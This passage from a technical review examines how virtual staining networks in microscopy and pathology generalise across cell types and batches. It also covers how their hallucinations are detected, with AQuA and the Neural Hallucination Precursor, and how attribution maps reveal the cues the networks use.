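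The improvement was visually small. For ovarian nuclei, the researchers call the two models' predictions almost indistinguishable, with differences in the shape and brightness of certain nuclei. Still, the shift did no harm there, and a detector that flagged every toxic well as OOD would have rejected predictions as good as the baseline's.

Tonks and colleagues suggest that healthy cultures contain more varied cells, including some with natural DNA damage, while strong drugs push cells into a few similar states. Another possible explanation is the number of cells. Each model trained on 21,000 image pairs, but the toxic images may have contained fewer cells because toxic drugs kill them. Training on equal numbers of cells would help separate the two explanations.

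### Transfer between cell types

New cell types were harder for the models. Models trained on ovarian cells did well on the nuclei and cytoplasm of lung cells by the pixel and cell scores, and occasionally even slightly beat the lung baseline, but their N-MAE was substantially higher. Checking only the images and cell outlines would have missed this error, which matters in a screen that depends on cell features.

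Transfer was worst for breast cells, whether they were used for training or testing. Models trained on breast cells left out many nuclei and much of the cytoplasm in lung images, which is a form of hallucination. Models trained on ovarian or lung cells also did poorly on breast cells. Good transfer to one cell type therefore did not predict good transfer to another, and swapping the training and test cell types usually changed the result.

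The breast images contained less than half as many cells as the ovarian images and about a third as many as the lung images. Tonks and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of fat in breast tissue. But these were cell lines grown in plastic wells, where density also depends on how many cells the laboratory adds and how fast they grow. Sparse images provide fewer training examples and look different from crowded ones. The experiment can't separate either effect from the biology of breast cells.

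The researchers then combined the shifts, testing models trained on non-toxic wells of one cell type on toxic wells of another. The largest increase in N-MAE over the baseline was 0.18, compared with 0.3 when only the cell type changed. The baseline in the combined test was trained on toxic wells, and the first experiment had shown that such models are often weaker. A weaker baseline makes the increase smaller, so the result doesn't show that two shifts are easier to handle than one.

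Comparison with a baseline is also misleading for the DNA-damage stain, because the baselines themselves were poor. Predicted damage spots differed clearly from the real ones in position and brightness, and N-MAE was noticeably higher than for the other two stains. Models trained on lung cells had slightly better pixel scores than the baselines for ovarian and breast cells, and barely higher N-MAE. These scores are weak evidence of transfer, since a model can match a poor baseline without having learned much about the spots.

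Earlier evidence was also mixed. According to Tonks and colleagues, Ounkomol and colleagues (2018) trained networks on human stem cells and found weaker results on a kidney line, a tumour line and heart muscle cells. The broad appearance was similar, but fine detail was better when the training and test cells were the same type. Tonks and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Christiansen and colleagues, in which pixel scores rose when networks trained on nerve cells were tested on a single well of a breast cancer line from another laboratory.

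### An artificial batch effect

The Cell Painting study by Cross-Zamirski and colleagues tested a different shift, with new batches and compounds but the same line of bone cancer cells. They trained on 3,000 images from 17 batches and tested on 273 images from two others. The predictions again scored better on pixels than on cell features. The average pixel correlation was 0.84, but the average correlation across 611 cell features was 0.45 for the better of their two networks. Thirty features had correlations above 0.8, while measures of how two stains overlap averaged 0.33.

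They also used the predicted images to find compounds whose effects resembled those of a known toxic drug. Real staining identified eight. Their GAN found four of the eight and flagged one other compound, while a network of the same design trained only on absolute error found five and flagged three others. The abstract reports the second network's sensitivity, 62.5%, alongside the GAN's specificity, 99.3%.

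On a two-dimensional map of the cell features, the predicted images formed groups separate from the real ones. The same researchers later called this gap a phantom "batch effect". Correlation can't detect the gap, because it would still be 1 if every predicted value equaled 0.8 times the real value plus 10. In that case, a nucleus with a real area of 200 would have a predicted area of 170, and a classifier trained on real images could misclassify it. Analysts therefore need to check for an offset before mixing predicted and real wells.

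*Class-Guided Image-to-Image Diffusion* (Cross-Zamirski, Anand and colleagues, 2023) replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The features of the generated images overlapped substantially with those of real images. The improvement may be due partly to an easier test, which used replicate plates with the same 290 treatments as the training plates and no notable batch effect between the real plates. The average correlation between generated and real features was 0.43. Real staining also varied, with a correlation of 0.57 between two replicate plates.

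The diffusion model also hallucinated phantom structures in the empty background when it was trained for too long. Giving the model each drug's target gene as an extra input caused another problem. The researchers compared the images using a pretrained network and counted how often a drug's five nearest neighbours included a drug with the same target. They found 28 matches with real Cell Painting and 51 with the predicted images, but the correlation with real cell features fell to 0.33. They concluded that the model had probably added noise patterns that made images with the same label look alike. A virtual stain that outperforms the real one on such a task is suspect, especially if the network has received information related to the answer.

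### Live cells on two microscopes

Recent work on living cells aims to make networks robust through more varied training. In 2025, Liu and colleagues published Cytoland, a collection of virtual staining models that they pretrained on unlabelled images and trained on artificially altered ones. They tested it across imaging settings, cell states and cell types. The Marine Biological Laboratory in Massachusetts announced that Cytoland "closes the generalization gap".

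A later study by a team that includes several of Cytoland's developers supports a more modest claim. In *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells*, Kalinin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on three-dimensional images of human stem cells, A549 lung cancer cells, or both. One network was VSCyto3D, a Cytoland design. The table gives its Dice scores, which compare structures outlined in the predicted and real images.

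| Structure | Stem cells, trained on stem cells | Stem cells, trained on A549 | Stem cells, trained on both | A549, trained on A549 | A549, trained on stem cells | A549, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Cell membrane | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Endoplasmic reticulum | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
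| Mitochondria | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

Training on both datasets removed almost all of the loss in performance, but that does not guarantee good predictions on a third cell type. Scores for the endoplasmic reticulum were low even on cell types seen in training, so the shift caused little of the poor performance on this structure in A549 cells.

The two cell types were imaged on different microscopes and with some different fluorescent labels, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of cell type. Kalinin and colleagues also tested the networks on kidney cells imaged on the A549 microscope. Networks trained on A549 cells lost less accuracy on the kidney cells than on the stem cells, which suggests that the microscope matters, although this test had only eight fields of view.

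The A549 recordings include cells infected with Zika or dengue virus, which rearrange the cell's internal structures over 20 hours. The training and test images came from different wells in the same pool of infected and uninfected cultures, so infection was not a clear test of an unseen condition. A diffusion-type network best preserved the average change in cell appearance, but networks trained to predict a single image generally placed structures more accurately.

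On the unfamiliar cell type, FNet3D, a network based on the design of Ounkomol and colleagues, produced images that could easily mislead a user. They still had the texture of fluorescence, but the structures had the wrong shape or were in the wrong place. Kalinin and colleagues used these known failures to test the quality scores. Several scores, including ordinary SSIM in at least one comparison, were as favorable for the failed images as for good ones.

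Even the scores that passed this test are hard to interpret on their own. On A549 nuclei, VSCyto3D trained on stem cells had a brightness-adjusted SSIM of 0.68, well below the 0.89 of the version trained on A549 but above its own 0.58 on stem cells. A fixed threshold of 0.6 would therefore have accepted this model's predictions on A549 and rejected those on the cell type it was trained on.

### What warning the user gets

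Most of these systems return an image with no indication of whether it is reliable. The quality scores all need a real stain for comparison, so they can't flag a bad prediction for a new unstained well. Tonks and colleagues trained three copies of each model in 2024 but reported only their average performance, and did not test whether disagreement between the copies identified bad predictions. *MONET* (2025), which predicts Cell Painting for time-lapse recordings, states that it is not a full replacement for real staining, but this general caution doesn't identify the doubtful cells.

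The variation between a generative model's samples could provide a more specific warning, by showing which measurements of which cells are uncertain. Tonks, Hood and colleagues (2026), in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Virtual Staining*, drew 1,000 virtual stains per image from Pix2PixHD and from a diffusion model. They judged the resulting range of values for each cell by

information gain = average log p(y | x) − average log p(y)

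where y is now the real value of a cell feature, p(y | x) is the probability density the model gives it, and p(y) is its density among all cells in the dataset. A score above zero means that the model's prediction is more informative than giving every cell the same overall distribution.

The score penalises overconfidence heavily. For example, if a feature has a standard deviation of 1 across cells and a model's predictions have a typical error of 0.5, the information gain is 0.69 when the model gives each prediction a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, but −9.7 when it gives the same predictions a standard deviation of 0.1.

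Pix2PixHD scored below zero on every feature, and only five of the diffusion model's results were above zero. Both models had produced realistic distributions of values across the whole dataset. The researchers conclude that Pix2PixHD assigned realistic values to the wrong cells. In the example they show, its ranges were also much narrower than the diffusion model's, so overconfidence probably explains part of its low score. Either way, those ranges would have misled a user who trusted them.

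This test included no deliberate distribution shift. The researchers split the images at random, so training and test images could come from the same plates. Whether the ranges would widen on an unfamiliar cell type is unknown. If they stayed narrow while the errors grew, users would get no warning of the larger errors.

For now, the most dependable check is to stain a few wells of each new cell type or treatment and compare the stained and predicted images, cell by cell, on the features the laboratory plans to use. In a live experiment, the laboratory can stain the cells after the last brightfield image, but this checks only the final time point. Kalinin and colleagues found that the ranking of their models changed during the recordings, so the laboratory should stain some wells earlier.

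## Hallucination detectors for virtual tissue staining

A laboratory can check a virtual stain of cultured cells by staining a few wells. In a hospital, a pathologist would normally have no real stained image to compare with the virtual one, because much of the appeal of virtual staining is that nobody has to stain the tissue. Two research groups have built detectors for this situation, but they defined a bad image differently. AQuA counted every image from a poorly trained network as bad and every image from a well-trained network as good. Neural Hallucination Precursor judged each image separately, by how much it differed from the real stain.

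### How AQuA works

AQuA comes from the University of California, Los Angeles, and *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* describes its latest version. The developers trained one network to turn an image of autofluorescence, the faint light that unstained tissue gives off when illuminated, into a virtual H&E image. They trained another to predict the autofluorescence image from an H&E image. Let x₀ be the recorded autofluorescence image, y₀ the virtual H&E image under test, S the staining network and R the reverse network. AQuA computes

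x₁ = R(y₀), y₁ = S(x₁), x₂ = R(y₁), y₂ = S(x₂), …

until it has five images of each kind.

If y₀ lacks a nucleus that is in the tissue, R has nothing to convert at that position, so x₁ should lack a signal that x₀ contains. Errors also tend to build up from cycle to cycle, which makes them easier to detect. Huang and colleagues checked restored images with similar cycles, but they could use a model of the optics for the return step. AQuA has to use a trained network, which can make its own errors.

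A classifier then gives all ten images a single score. Within it, a network trained on everyday photographs converts each image into features, and a few small layers trained on labelled virtual stains combine them. AQuA averages the scores of several classifiers (four for kidney, five for lung) and compares the average with a threshold. The developers chose the threshold that caught every bad image in a validation set, then applied it to new images.

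On kidney tissue, AQuA had an accuracy and a sensitivity of 99.8%. The paper's results section gives about 2,100 test images, but that is the size of the training and validation set. The methods section lists 988 test images, which matches the 76 tissue fields and 13 staining networks (76 × 13 = 988). With 988 images, the percentages correspond to one missed bad image and one false alarm. Each field appears 13 times and all the fields come from three patients, so the test covers much less variety than the number of images suggests.

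On 2,412 lung images, all from one patient, accuracy was 97.8% and sensitivity was 99.5%, which implies about 5 missed bad images and 48 false alarms.

Three pathologists also judged 200 virtual images from each organ, half of them from poorly trained networks, without seeing the real stains. All three agreed on whether to pass or fail 127 kidney images and 99 lung images, and the developers compared AQuA with the pathologists on these images only. AQuA accepted all 125 of these images that came from well-trained networks and rejected all 101 that came from poorly trained ones. The pathologists failed two of the 125 and passed some of the 101.

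At least some of those passes were serious mistakes. Kidney images that the pathologists had accepted were missing several nuclei from the tubules and the glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units. The developers also describe a lung transplant patient whose real stain showed many immune cells, a sign of rejection. A poorly trained network produced a convincing image that left out many of these cells' nuclei. A pathologist relying on that image could have concluded that the body was not rejecting the lung.

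AQuA's developers call its performance superhuman, but AQuA also had the autofluorescence recording, while the pathologists saw only the virtual images. The result is good evidence that a pathologist's approval can't rule out a hallucination. Whether AQuA can rule one out depends on how the developers decided which images were bad.

### What the labels measure

Developers usually save copies of a network as training proceeds. AQuA's developers classified early copies with a high validation loss as poor and late copies with a low loss as good, and left out those near the boundary. A pathologist confirmed the classification. The developers then gave each image the label of the copy that produced it.

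AQuA's 99.8% accuracy measures how well it recognises the output of poorly trained networks, not how often it would catch an occasional hallucination from the network a hospital had chosen to use. Images are labelled by the network that produced them, although a poorly trained network may stain an easy field correctly. Suppose a good network hallucinates in 3 of 100 images. All 100 are labelled "good", so a detector that passes them all scores 100%, and one that flags the three hallucinations loses accuracy. This objection comes from Oh, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues (2024), who point out in *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* that even well-trained networks hallucinate.

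For example, AQuA accepted a lung image that the pathologists agreed was unacceptable. The image came from a good network and consisted almost entirely of red blood cells. The developers describe this as AQuA's only miss relative to the pathologists, and attribute it to a shortage of such images in the training data. Accepting the image was correct by the network-based label, however, so it counts towards AQuA's 100% acceptance rate on images from good networks.

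The developers also found that images from good and poor networks had heavily overlapping scores on PSNR and other standard measures, even though these measures compare each image with the real stain. They conclude that the measures can't detect false tissue structures, which is plausible, since a missing nucleus changes few pixels. But many images from poor networks may instead have been about as accurate as images from good ones. AQuA could then have separated the two groups partly by a texture or colour typical of unfinished training, without finding an error in every image.

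The developers addressed this concern by testing AQuA on a different kind of failure. They trained a network on only 66 pairs of image fields, compared with 1,054 for the full training and validation set. The network overfitted, so on new tissue it blurred details and missed many nuclei. AQuA had learned only from networks stopped too early, yet it rejected every image from the overfitted network, so it must recognise more than the marks of early stopping. But the developers again labelled the images by network, and this network's errors were widespread, so the test does not show whether AQuA can find a rare error in otherwise good output.

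AQuA also transferred between organs, with a sensitivity of 98.9% when its classifiers were trained on one organ and tested on the other. This high sensitivity is useful only if the detector still accepts good images, because a detector that rejects every image has a sensitivity of 100%.

The developers came closer to labelling images individually when they tested AQuA on real H&E slides of lung tissue from 49 sites. A pathologist labelled the slides and checked that each cropped image matched its slide's label. After further training on ten good slides, AQuA was 87.6% accurate on 989 images. This lower accuracy shows that the 99.8% figure may not carry over to other labels and tissue sources. It doesn't show how AQuA would perform on individually labelled virtual stains, because the task involved staining and preparation faults, not hallucinations.

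Labels based on networks are well suited to deciding whether to approve a network at all. The developers averaged AQuA's scores over 20 random images from each lung network and separated the good networks from the poor ones without error. A hospital could repeat this test after replacing a microscope or changing how it prepares tissue.

### Out-of-distribution inputs and hallucinated outputs

Oh and colleagues define hallucination by comparing each virtual image with the real stain of the same tissue. They choose an image similarity measure Q, such as PSNR or SSIM, and treat a lower Q as a more severe hallucination. This definition covers colour errors across the whole image as well as invented or missing structures, because both lower Q. Its advantage is that it judges each image separately, since an image can be better or worse than its network's usual output.

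From this definition they argue that being OOD is neither necessary nor sufficient for hallucination. They begin with the causes, which they tested mainly on a Pix2PixHD network. Its input was images of prostate tissue made by stimulated Raman scattering (SRS), which uses lasers to map chemical bonds without dye, and its output was virtual H&E. They worsened one part of the process at a time:

| Stage | Possible cause of hallucination | Experiment |
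|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Noise in the input | Add noise to the SRS images |
| Data collection | Too little information in the input | Remove half of the SRS spectral bands |
| Training | Unfinished training | Stop training early |
| Training | Many different networks fit the data | Use CycleGAN, which learns without matched image pairs |
| Use | Distribution shift | Corrupt the test images |
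| Use | Deliberate attack | Make tiny changes that mislead the network |

Each change reduced the average SSIM. The causes in the first four rows can affect images that closely resemble the training data. For example, too little information in the input can cause hallucinations on familiar samples, as it does in image restoration. An in-distribution input can therefore still lead to a hallucination.

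To show that OOD input is not sufficient for failure either, Oh and colleagues compared the SSIM of each image before and after corrupting the input. The corruption slightly lowered the average SSIM and caused a few clear failures, but the network stained most corrupted inputs nearly as well as the originals. The number of failures depends on the strength of the corruption, so this result is not a general estimate, but some good stains from OOD inputs are enough to show that OOD input does not always cause failure. In the GSK drug screens, networks trained on healthy cells also stained damaged ones at least as well as the baselines did.

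A detector that finds every OOD input can still miss most hallucinations. Suppose a laboratory virtually stains 1,000 patches (small square crops of a slide), of which 100 are OOD. The model hallucinates on 10 of the OOD patches and 45 of the other 900, so its hallucination rate is twice as high on OOD patches (10% compared with 5%). A perfect OOD detector would flag all 100 OOD patches but catch only 10 of the 55 hallucinations, and the other 90 flags would be false alarms. Its AUC for detecting hallucinations would be about 0.54, barely better than guessing.

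Novel content should also be handled differently in virtual staining than in classification. A classifier should reject every cell of a new type because it has no correct label for it, but a staining network does not choose from a list of labels and may colour an unfamiliar cell type correctly. Oh and colleagues therefore argue that new tissue types should not automatically count as failures, although some will be, as the breast cell lines were in the GSK experiments.

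They make the same point about outliers, which are unusual images within the original distribution. On a two-dimensional map of their network's latent space, some isolated images had a good Q, while some images in crowded regions had a poor Q. Such maps distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments with corrupted images.

An OOD alarm can still alert a laboratory that a new scanner has changed its images or that a detector's threshold may no longer be suitable, but it can't replace checking the output.

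### The Neural Hallucination Precursor

Oh and colleagues' detector, the Neural Hallucination Precursor (NHP), checks for signs of hallucination inside the staining network. It builds on a standard OOD method that measures how far an image's latent vector lies from those of the training images. NHP measures the distance only to training images that the network stained well.

To set it up, a laboratory needs input patches with matching real stains, which can come from the training set. Oh and colleagues used about 3,000 to 7,000 per task. When they tried smaller sets on some of the tasks, NHP usually still worked well with 100 to 200 patches, although the SRS task needed about 1,000. The procedure is:

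1. Stain each patch virtually and compare the result with the real stain.
2. Discard the worst fraction, *q*, according to each similarity measure.
3. Pass the remaining patches through the staining network and record the activations at one layer.
4. Average the activations over each patch, which leaves one vector per patch with one number for each channel of the layer.

These vectors form the bank. A new patch with latent vector z receives the score

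f = −r_k · ‖z‖^γ

Here ‖z‖ is the length of z, which Oh and colleagues call the feature norm. To find r_k, the program rescales z and every vector in the bank to length 1, then measures the distance from z to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. The exponent γ controls how much the original length affects the score. A more negative score means a higher risk of hallucination.

Suppose the bank contains the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and a new patch gives z = (3, 4). Its length is 5 and its direction is (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.28 from (0.8, 0.6), the nearer of the two. With *k* = 1, the score is −0.28 if γ = 0, −1.41 if γ = 1, and −0.06 if γ = −1. A patch with the same direction but a length of 1 scores −0.28 in all three cases. Long vectors are therefore treated as more suspicious when γ is positive and less suspicious when it is negative.

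Oh and colleagues can't fully explain why length is informative, so they choose the layer, *q*, *k* and γ empirically. They hold back some of the matched patches, including badly stained ones, try many combinations of settings, and keep the one that best ranks the held-back patches by quality. The best values of *k* and γ varied widely, even between runs on the same task. The best *q* was consistently 75%, the highest value they tried, so the bank contained at most the best-stained quarter of the patches.

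Once the bank is built, scoring takes little memory or time. A bank of 5,000 vectors with 64 numbers each takes up 1.28 megabytes, and finding a patch's neighbours takes less than a millisecond. AQuA needs one to two seconds per field because it has to run two more networks repeatedly. These times aren't directly comparable, since the fields are larger than NHP's patches. Speed still matters because a whole slide contains so many patches.

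### Hallucination Rejection Preference

Oh and colleagues test a detector by letting it reject patches. They remove the most suspicious patch, then the next, and so on, and track the average quality of those that remain. If the detector works, the average rises as it rejects more. They summarise this curve by the area under it, A, which is the average height of the curve and not the ROC AUC. The Hallucination Rejection Preference (HRP) is

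HRP = (A_detector − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

where A_random comes from rejecting patches at random and A_ideal from rejecting them in true order of quality.

If three patches have qualities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, random rejection keeps the expected average at 0.70. Ideal rejection removes the 0.5 and then the 0.7, so the average rises from 0.70 to 0.80 to 0.90, and A_ideal is 0.80. On a larger test set with the same areas for random and ideal rejection, a detector with an area of 0.75 has an HRP of (0.75 − 0.70) / (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.5, which means it achieves half the improvement of perfect ranking. A detector that tends to reject good patches first has a negative HRP.

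HRP measures how well a detector ranks images, without a fixed threshold between good and bad ones. An HRP of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the detector catches half of the hallucinations, and it can't be compared with AQuA's accuracy of 99.8%.

### Comparison with ensembles and GAN-based scores

The main experiment covered seven staining tasks. One converted SRS images to H&E in prostate cancer. Two predicted immune-cell markers from a DNA dye in kidney cancer, and four predicted stains for particular proteins from H&E in breast cancer. For each task, Oh and colleagues trained two network designs from ten random starting points each, for a total of 140 networks. The table gives HRP averaged over PSNR, multi-scale SSIM, and LPIPS, which compares images by their activations in a pretrained network.

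| Detector | Average HRP |
|---|---|
| NHP | 52.4% |
| NHP without the feature norm | 47.8% |
| Ten-member deep ensemble | 42.4% |
| NHP without discarding badly stained patches | 40.1% |
| Four-member deep ensemble | 13.3% |
| f-AnoGAN | 3.3% |
| ALOCC | −0.7% |
| ALAD | −3.8% |

NHP's HRP was positive in all 14 combinations of task and network design, ranging from 33.5% to 69.3%. A score of 100% was impossible because the three similarity measures rank the same patches differently.

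Keeping the badly stained patches in the bank lowered the average by 12 points, and the result for Pix2PixHD on the SRS task by 28 points. This supports the distinction between OOD and hallucination detection. Distance from a bank of all the training patches measures how unfamiliar a patch is, so it is an OOD score. The same distance detects hallucinations much better when the bank excludes the badly stained patches.

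The ensembles scored a patch by how closely their members' virtual stains agreed. The ten-member ensemble clearly beat NHP in only one of the 14 combinations, and it required training ten staining networks. Oh and colleagues suggest that the members sometimes produce similar hallucinations. Ensembles of restoration networks also fail to reveal such shared errors.

The last three rows of the table cover scores based on GANs. ALOCC scores the virtual stain with the discriminator, the GAN's second network, so it can't flag a realistic image of the wrong tissue. ALAD and f-AnoGAN translate the input into a virtual stain and back, then measure how much the result differs from the original input. Both need a network that translates the stain back, so Oh and colleagues could test them only on the 40 CycleGAN networks for breast tissue.

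These scores use principles related to AQuA's, but they have no classifier trained on labelled good and bad stains, and they don't follow the images through five cycles. Their near-zero results suggest that translating an image back once and measuring the mismatch is not enough on these tasks. Oh and colleagues add that the scores might do better with careful tuning. They did not run AQuA, so we don't know which of the two detectors is better. A fair comparison would require running both on the same virtual stains, judging each image against its real stain, and including hallucinations from well-trained networks.

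### Corrupted inputs and deliberate attacks

Oh and colleagues hypothesised that a harmless shift would leave the latent vector close to the bank, while a shift that causes hallucination would move it away. If so, NHP could avoid flagging harmless unfamiliar inputs even though the bank contains only familiar images.

They tested this by corrupting the test images with noise, blur and changes in contrast. They also added compression, colour variation, pen marks and bubbles to the breast tissue images. Average HRP was 49.6%, slightly below the 52.4% on the original test images. In a harder test, they made tiny changes to each input, chosen to push the virtual stain as far as possible from the real stain or from the network's original output. Average HRP in this test was 44.9%.

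NHP can therefore still rank patches by quality after these shifts. But Oh and colleagues calculated HRP separately for the original, corrupted and attacked images, which can hide a problem with thresholds. If a new scanner lowered every patch's score by 0.3 without harming the stains, the ranking and the HRP would stay the same, but a threshold set on the old scanner might reject nearly every patch. A laboratory would have to check how many good patches its existing threshold rejects on the new scanner.

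The attacks also targeted only the staining network. An attacker who knew about NHP could look for a change that alters the stain but keeps the latent vector close to the bank. AQuA's developers expect its repeated translations to protect it against such attacks, but they don't describe testing this.

### Fewer hallucinations, weaker monitoring

Oh and colleagues compared the 20 networks for each task and found that networks with higher average quality frequently had a lower HRP, so the network with the best average quality is not necessarily the easiest to monitor. A high HRP on one kind of test image also did not guarantee a high HRP on another.

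This affects which network a laboratory should choose. Suppose network A hallucinates in 200 of 10,000 patches and its detector catches half of them, so 100 reach the pathologist. Network B hallucinates in 500 of 10,000 patches, but its detector catches 90% of them, so 50 reach the pathologist. Network B is safer if the laboratory can stain the rejected patches chemically, even though it hallucinates more often.

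Oh and colleagues speculate that better networks pack their latent vectors more tightly, which leaves less distance between good and bad patches. The correlation could also come from how HRP works. If nearly all of a network's patches have a quality between 0.90 and 0.91, the detector has to rank differences that may be mostly noise, and a low HRP does little harm. The 20 networks for each task also consist of ten copies of each of two designs. If one design stains better and is harder to monitor, that difference alone could produce much of the correlation.

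Even so, average image quality is not a substitute for testing the detector on the network that the laboratory intends to use.

### Dependence on the image measure

NHP learns to predict whatever similarity measure its user chooses, so it reproduces that measure's faults. A speck of dirt on the real stained slide lowers Q even if the virtual image correctly leaves it out. If such cases are common in the calibration data, NHP may learn to flag good virtual stains.

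The breast cancer tasks have a more basic problem: their H&E images and protein stains come from neighbouring slices of tissue, so individual cells don't match exactly. A correct virtual stain can therefore have a low Q. NHP's average HRP was 58% on these four tasks and 44% on the other three, so it did better where the reference was less exact. One possible reason is that misalignment affects densely textured patches most, and these patches are also easy to recognise. A detector could then gain HRP by flagging dense tissue, whether or not the stain is right. Comparing patches with similar texture would test this conjecture.

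Oh and colleagues also retrained and tested NHP with measures closer to medical use. For the immune cell markers in kidney cancer, they measured the brightness of the predicted stain inside the outlines of real cells. NHP had an average HRP of 43.7%, compared with 32.9% for the ten-member ensemble. For the SRS task, they compared tissue structure using two networks trained on pathology images. NHP scored 33.4%, compared with 35.2% for the ten-member ensemble and 34.3% for the four-member ensemble.

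The last figure is surprising because the four-member ensemble had averaged only about 3% on the same task with the standard measures. Changing the quality measure alone made it competitive with NHP. The headline average of 13.3% is therefore a poor guide to how useful a small ensemble could be to a pathologist.

*Towards Pathology-Aware Evaluation and Scalable Preprocessing for Virtual Staining*, a University of Waterloo thesis, proposes a measure called PaPIS, which compares images using features from a network trained to segment cells. The thesis reports that PaPIS tracks the quality of tissue images more closely than traditional measures do. PaPIS still requires the real stain, so it could calibrate NHP but not replace it.

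To check NHP against human judgement, Oh and colleagues took patches from the top and bottom 10% of its scores on the SRS task. A pathologist who co-authored the paper compared a high-scoring patch with a low-scoring one in each of 22 trials. He saw the real and virtual images of each patch, but not the scores, and chose the patch that looked more hallucinated. Agreement with NHP counted as +1, a tie as 0 and disagreement as −1, and the average was 0.41.

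An average of 0.41 means nine more agreements than disagreements. If there was one tie, for example, the pathologist agreed with NHP 15 times and disagreed 6 times. Guessing would produce at least 15 agreements in 21 trials about 4% of the time, so NHP probably captures something that a pathologist would recognise. But the test was easy because the pairs came from opposite ends of the scale, and patches near a realistic rejection threshold would be harder to tell apart. The test also involved only one pathologist and one staining task.

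Small errors are also hard for NHP to detect because it averages the activations over a patch 256 pixels wide. If a false dividing cell changes the activations by 10 units over 1% of the patch, the average moves by only 0.1. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that searches for single tumour cells or dividing cells may need a finer method. Even when NHP correctly flags a patch, the pathologist still has to work out which structure is wrong. The latent vector helps little with this because its numbers have no readable meaning, a problem that researchers working on interpretable features are trying to solve.

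## Attribution maps and counterfactual images

Attribution maps and counterfactual images connect a network's output to particular parts of an image, whereas NHP gives a whole patch a single score. An attribution map marks the pixels that influenced the output. A counterfactual image is a copy of the input changed just enough to alter the output, so comparing it with the original shows a cue that the network uses.

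Rotem and Zaritsky review such methods for biological images in *Visual interpretability of bioimaging deep learning models* (2024), mainly as a way to form hypotheses. According to *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling*, they distinguish explaining a decision (describing its cause) from interpreting it (turning that explanation into biological insight). For example, a map that highlights the rim of a nucleus explains a label, but a biologist still has to work out whether the rim's thickness, texture or brightness matters. These methods can also show that a network relies on something other than the cell.

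### Attribution from gradients

The simplest attribution map uses the gradient, which measures how much a class score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. If the score is 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of two pixels, the gradient is (3, 0.5), so the first pixel has six times the influence of the second. A common variant multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness.

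Gradients can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Suppose a score rises in step with a spot's brightness until both reach 1, then stays flat. At a brightness of 3 the gradient is zero, although the spot produced the entire score. Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline image b, usually black, and changing it gradually into the real image x:

attribution of pixel *k* = (x_k − b_k) · average of ∂f/∂x_k along the way

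In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 after that, so it averages 1/3. The attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the full score.

Grad-CAM uses the activations of a layer inside the network, where each channel forms a small map of the image:

1. Record the activations A_c for each channel *c*.
2. Calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in a channel, and average these gradients to get the channel's weight, w_c.
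3. At each position, add up w_c · A_c over the channels and replace any negative total with zero.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

With two channels weighted 2 and −1, a position with activations of 3 and 1 gets a value of 5, while one with activations of 1 and 4 gets −2, which becomes zero. The maps are coarse because the layer usually has far fewer positions than the image has pixels. If it has 7 positions across a crop 128 pixels wide, each covers a width of about 18 pixels.

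### Attribution by masking

Masking methods need only the network's outputs. RISE, as *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) describes it, hides random parts of the image many times and records the network's confidence each time. A pixel's importance is

(1 / (N · p)) · Σ confidence with mask *n* · mask *n* at that pixel

where N is the number of masks and p is the chance that a mask leaves the pixel visible. The mask equals 1 where the image is visible and 0 where it is hidden, so the formula gives roughly the average confidence when the pixel is visible. Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.9 when a nucleus is visible and 0.3 when it is hidden, and half the masks hide it. The nucleus has an importance of 0.9, and an irrelevant patch of background has an importance of 0.6.

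Other methods learn a single mask. *NeuroMask* (2019) starts from a random mask and adjusts it step by step until it covers the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier. The idea also works for networks that output an image. If g predicts a fluorescent label from a brightfield image x, a developer can look for the mask m that minimises

‖g(m · x + (1 − m) · noise) − g(x)‖² + λ · average of m

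The first term keeps the predicted label close to the original prediction, and the second keeps the mask small. The result shows which brightfield regions the prediction depends on. Zaritsky Lab's code repository *Confidence Prediction for In-Silico Labeling* includes a model that produces importance masks for one organelle in a single cell, and the sample data is for the nuclear envelope.

Hiding part of an image can itself push the image out of distribution. A black square in a brightfield image is unlike anything in the training set, so a drop in confidence may come from the square rather than from the loss of what it covers. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) raise this problem in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* and replace features with realistic alternatives instead of removing them.

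### Networks that use the background

Gopalakrishnan, Ma and Xie (2024) found in *Grad-CAMO* that a microscopy network relied heavily on cues outside the cell it was supposed to describe. Their three-dimensional Cell Painting images contained 52,311 liver cells, each untreated or given one of five doses of the drug stavudine. They cropped the images around each cell and trained the network to identify the dose, intending to use its internal activations as a description of the cell. The network was 85% accurate on wells absent from training.

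Grad-CAM maps showed that the network sometimes used the central cell, sometimes a neighbour and sometimes background in which people could see nothing informative. To check thousands of cells, the researchers calculated

Grad-CAMO score = total attribution inside the cell's outline / total attribution in the crop

The average score was 0.26, and only 30% of cells scored above 0.25. These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a map spread evenly over the crop would score 0.15 if the cell filled 15% of it. Grad-CAM's coarse resolution lowers the score, since attribution centred on a small cell spills outside its outline.

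Using a neighbour is a reasonable way to identify the dose, because every cell in a well received the same one, but it is a serious fault in a description of a single cell. Reliance on the background is more worrying, and the plate layout may explain it. Each dose occupied one row of the plate. The researchers trained on wells in one column and tested on wells in the next, so any technical difference between rows would have predicted the dose in both sets. The 85% accuracy therefore can't rule out plate position as a shortcut. The latent vectors also clustered by which of four sites in the well the microscope had photographed, and a correction based on control cells did not remove this clustering from the treated cells.

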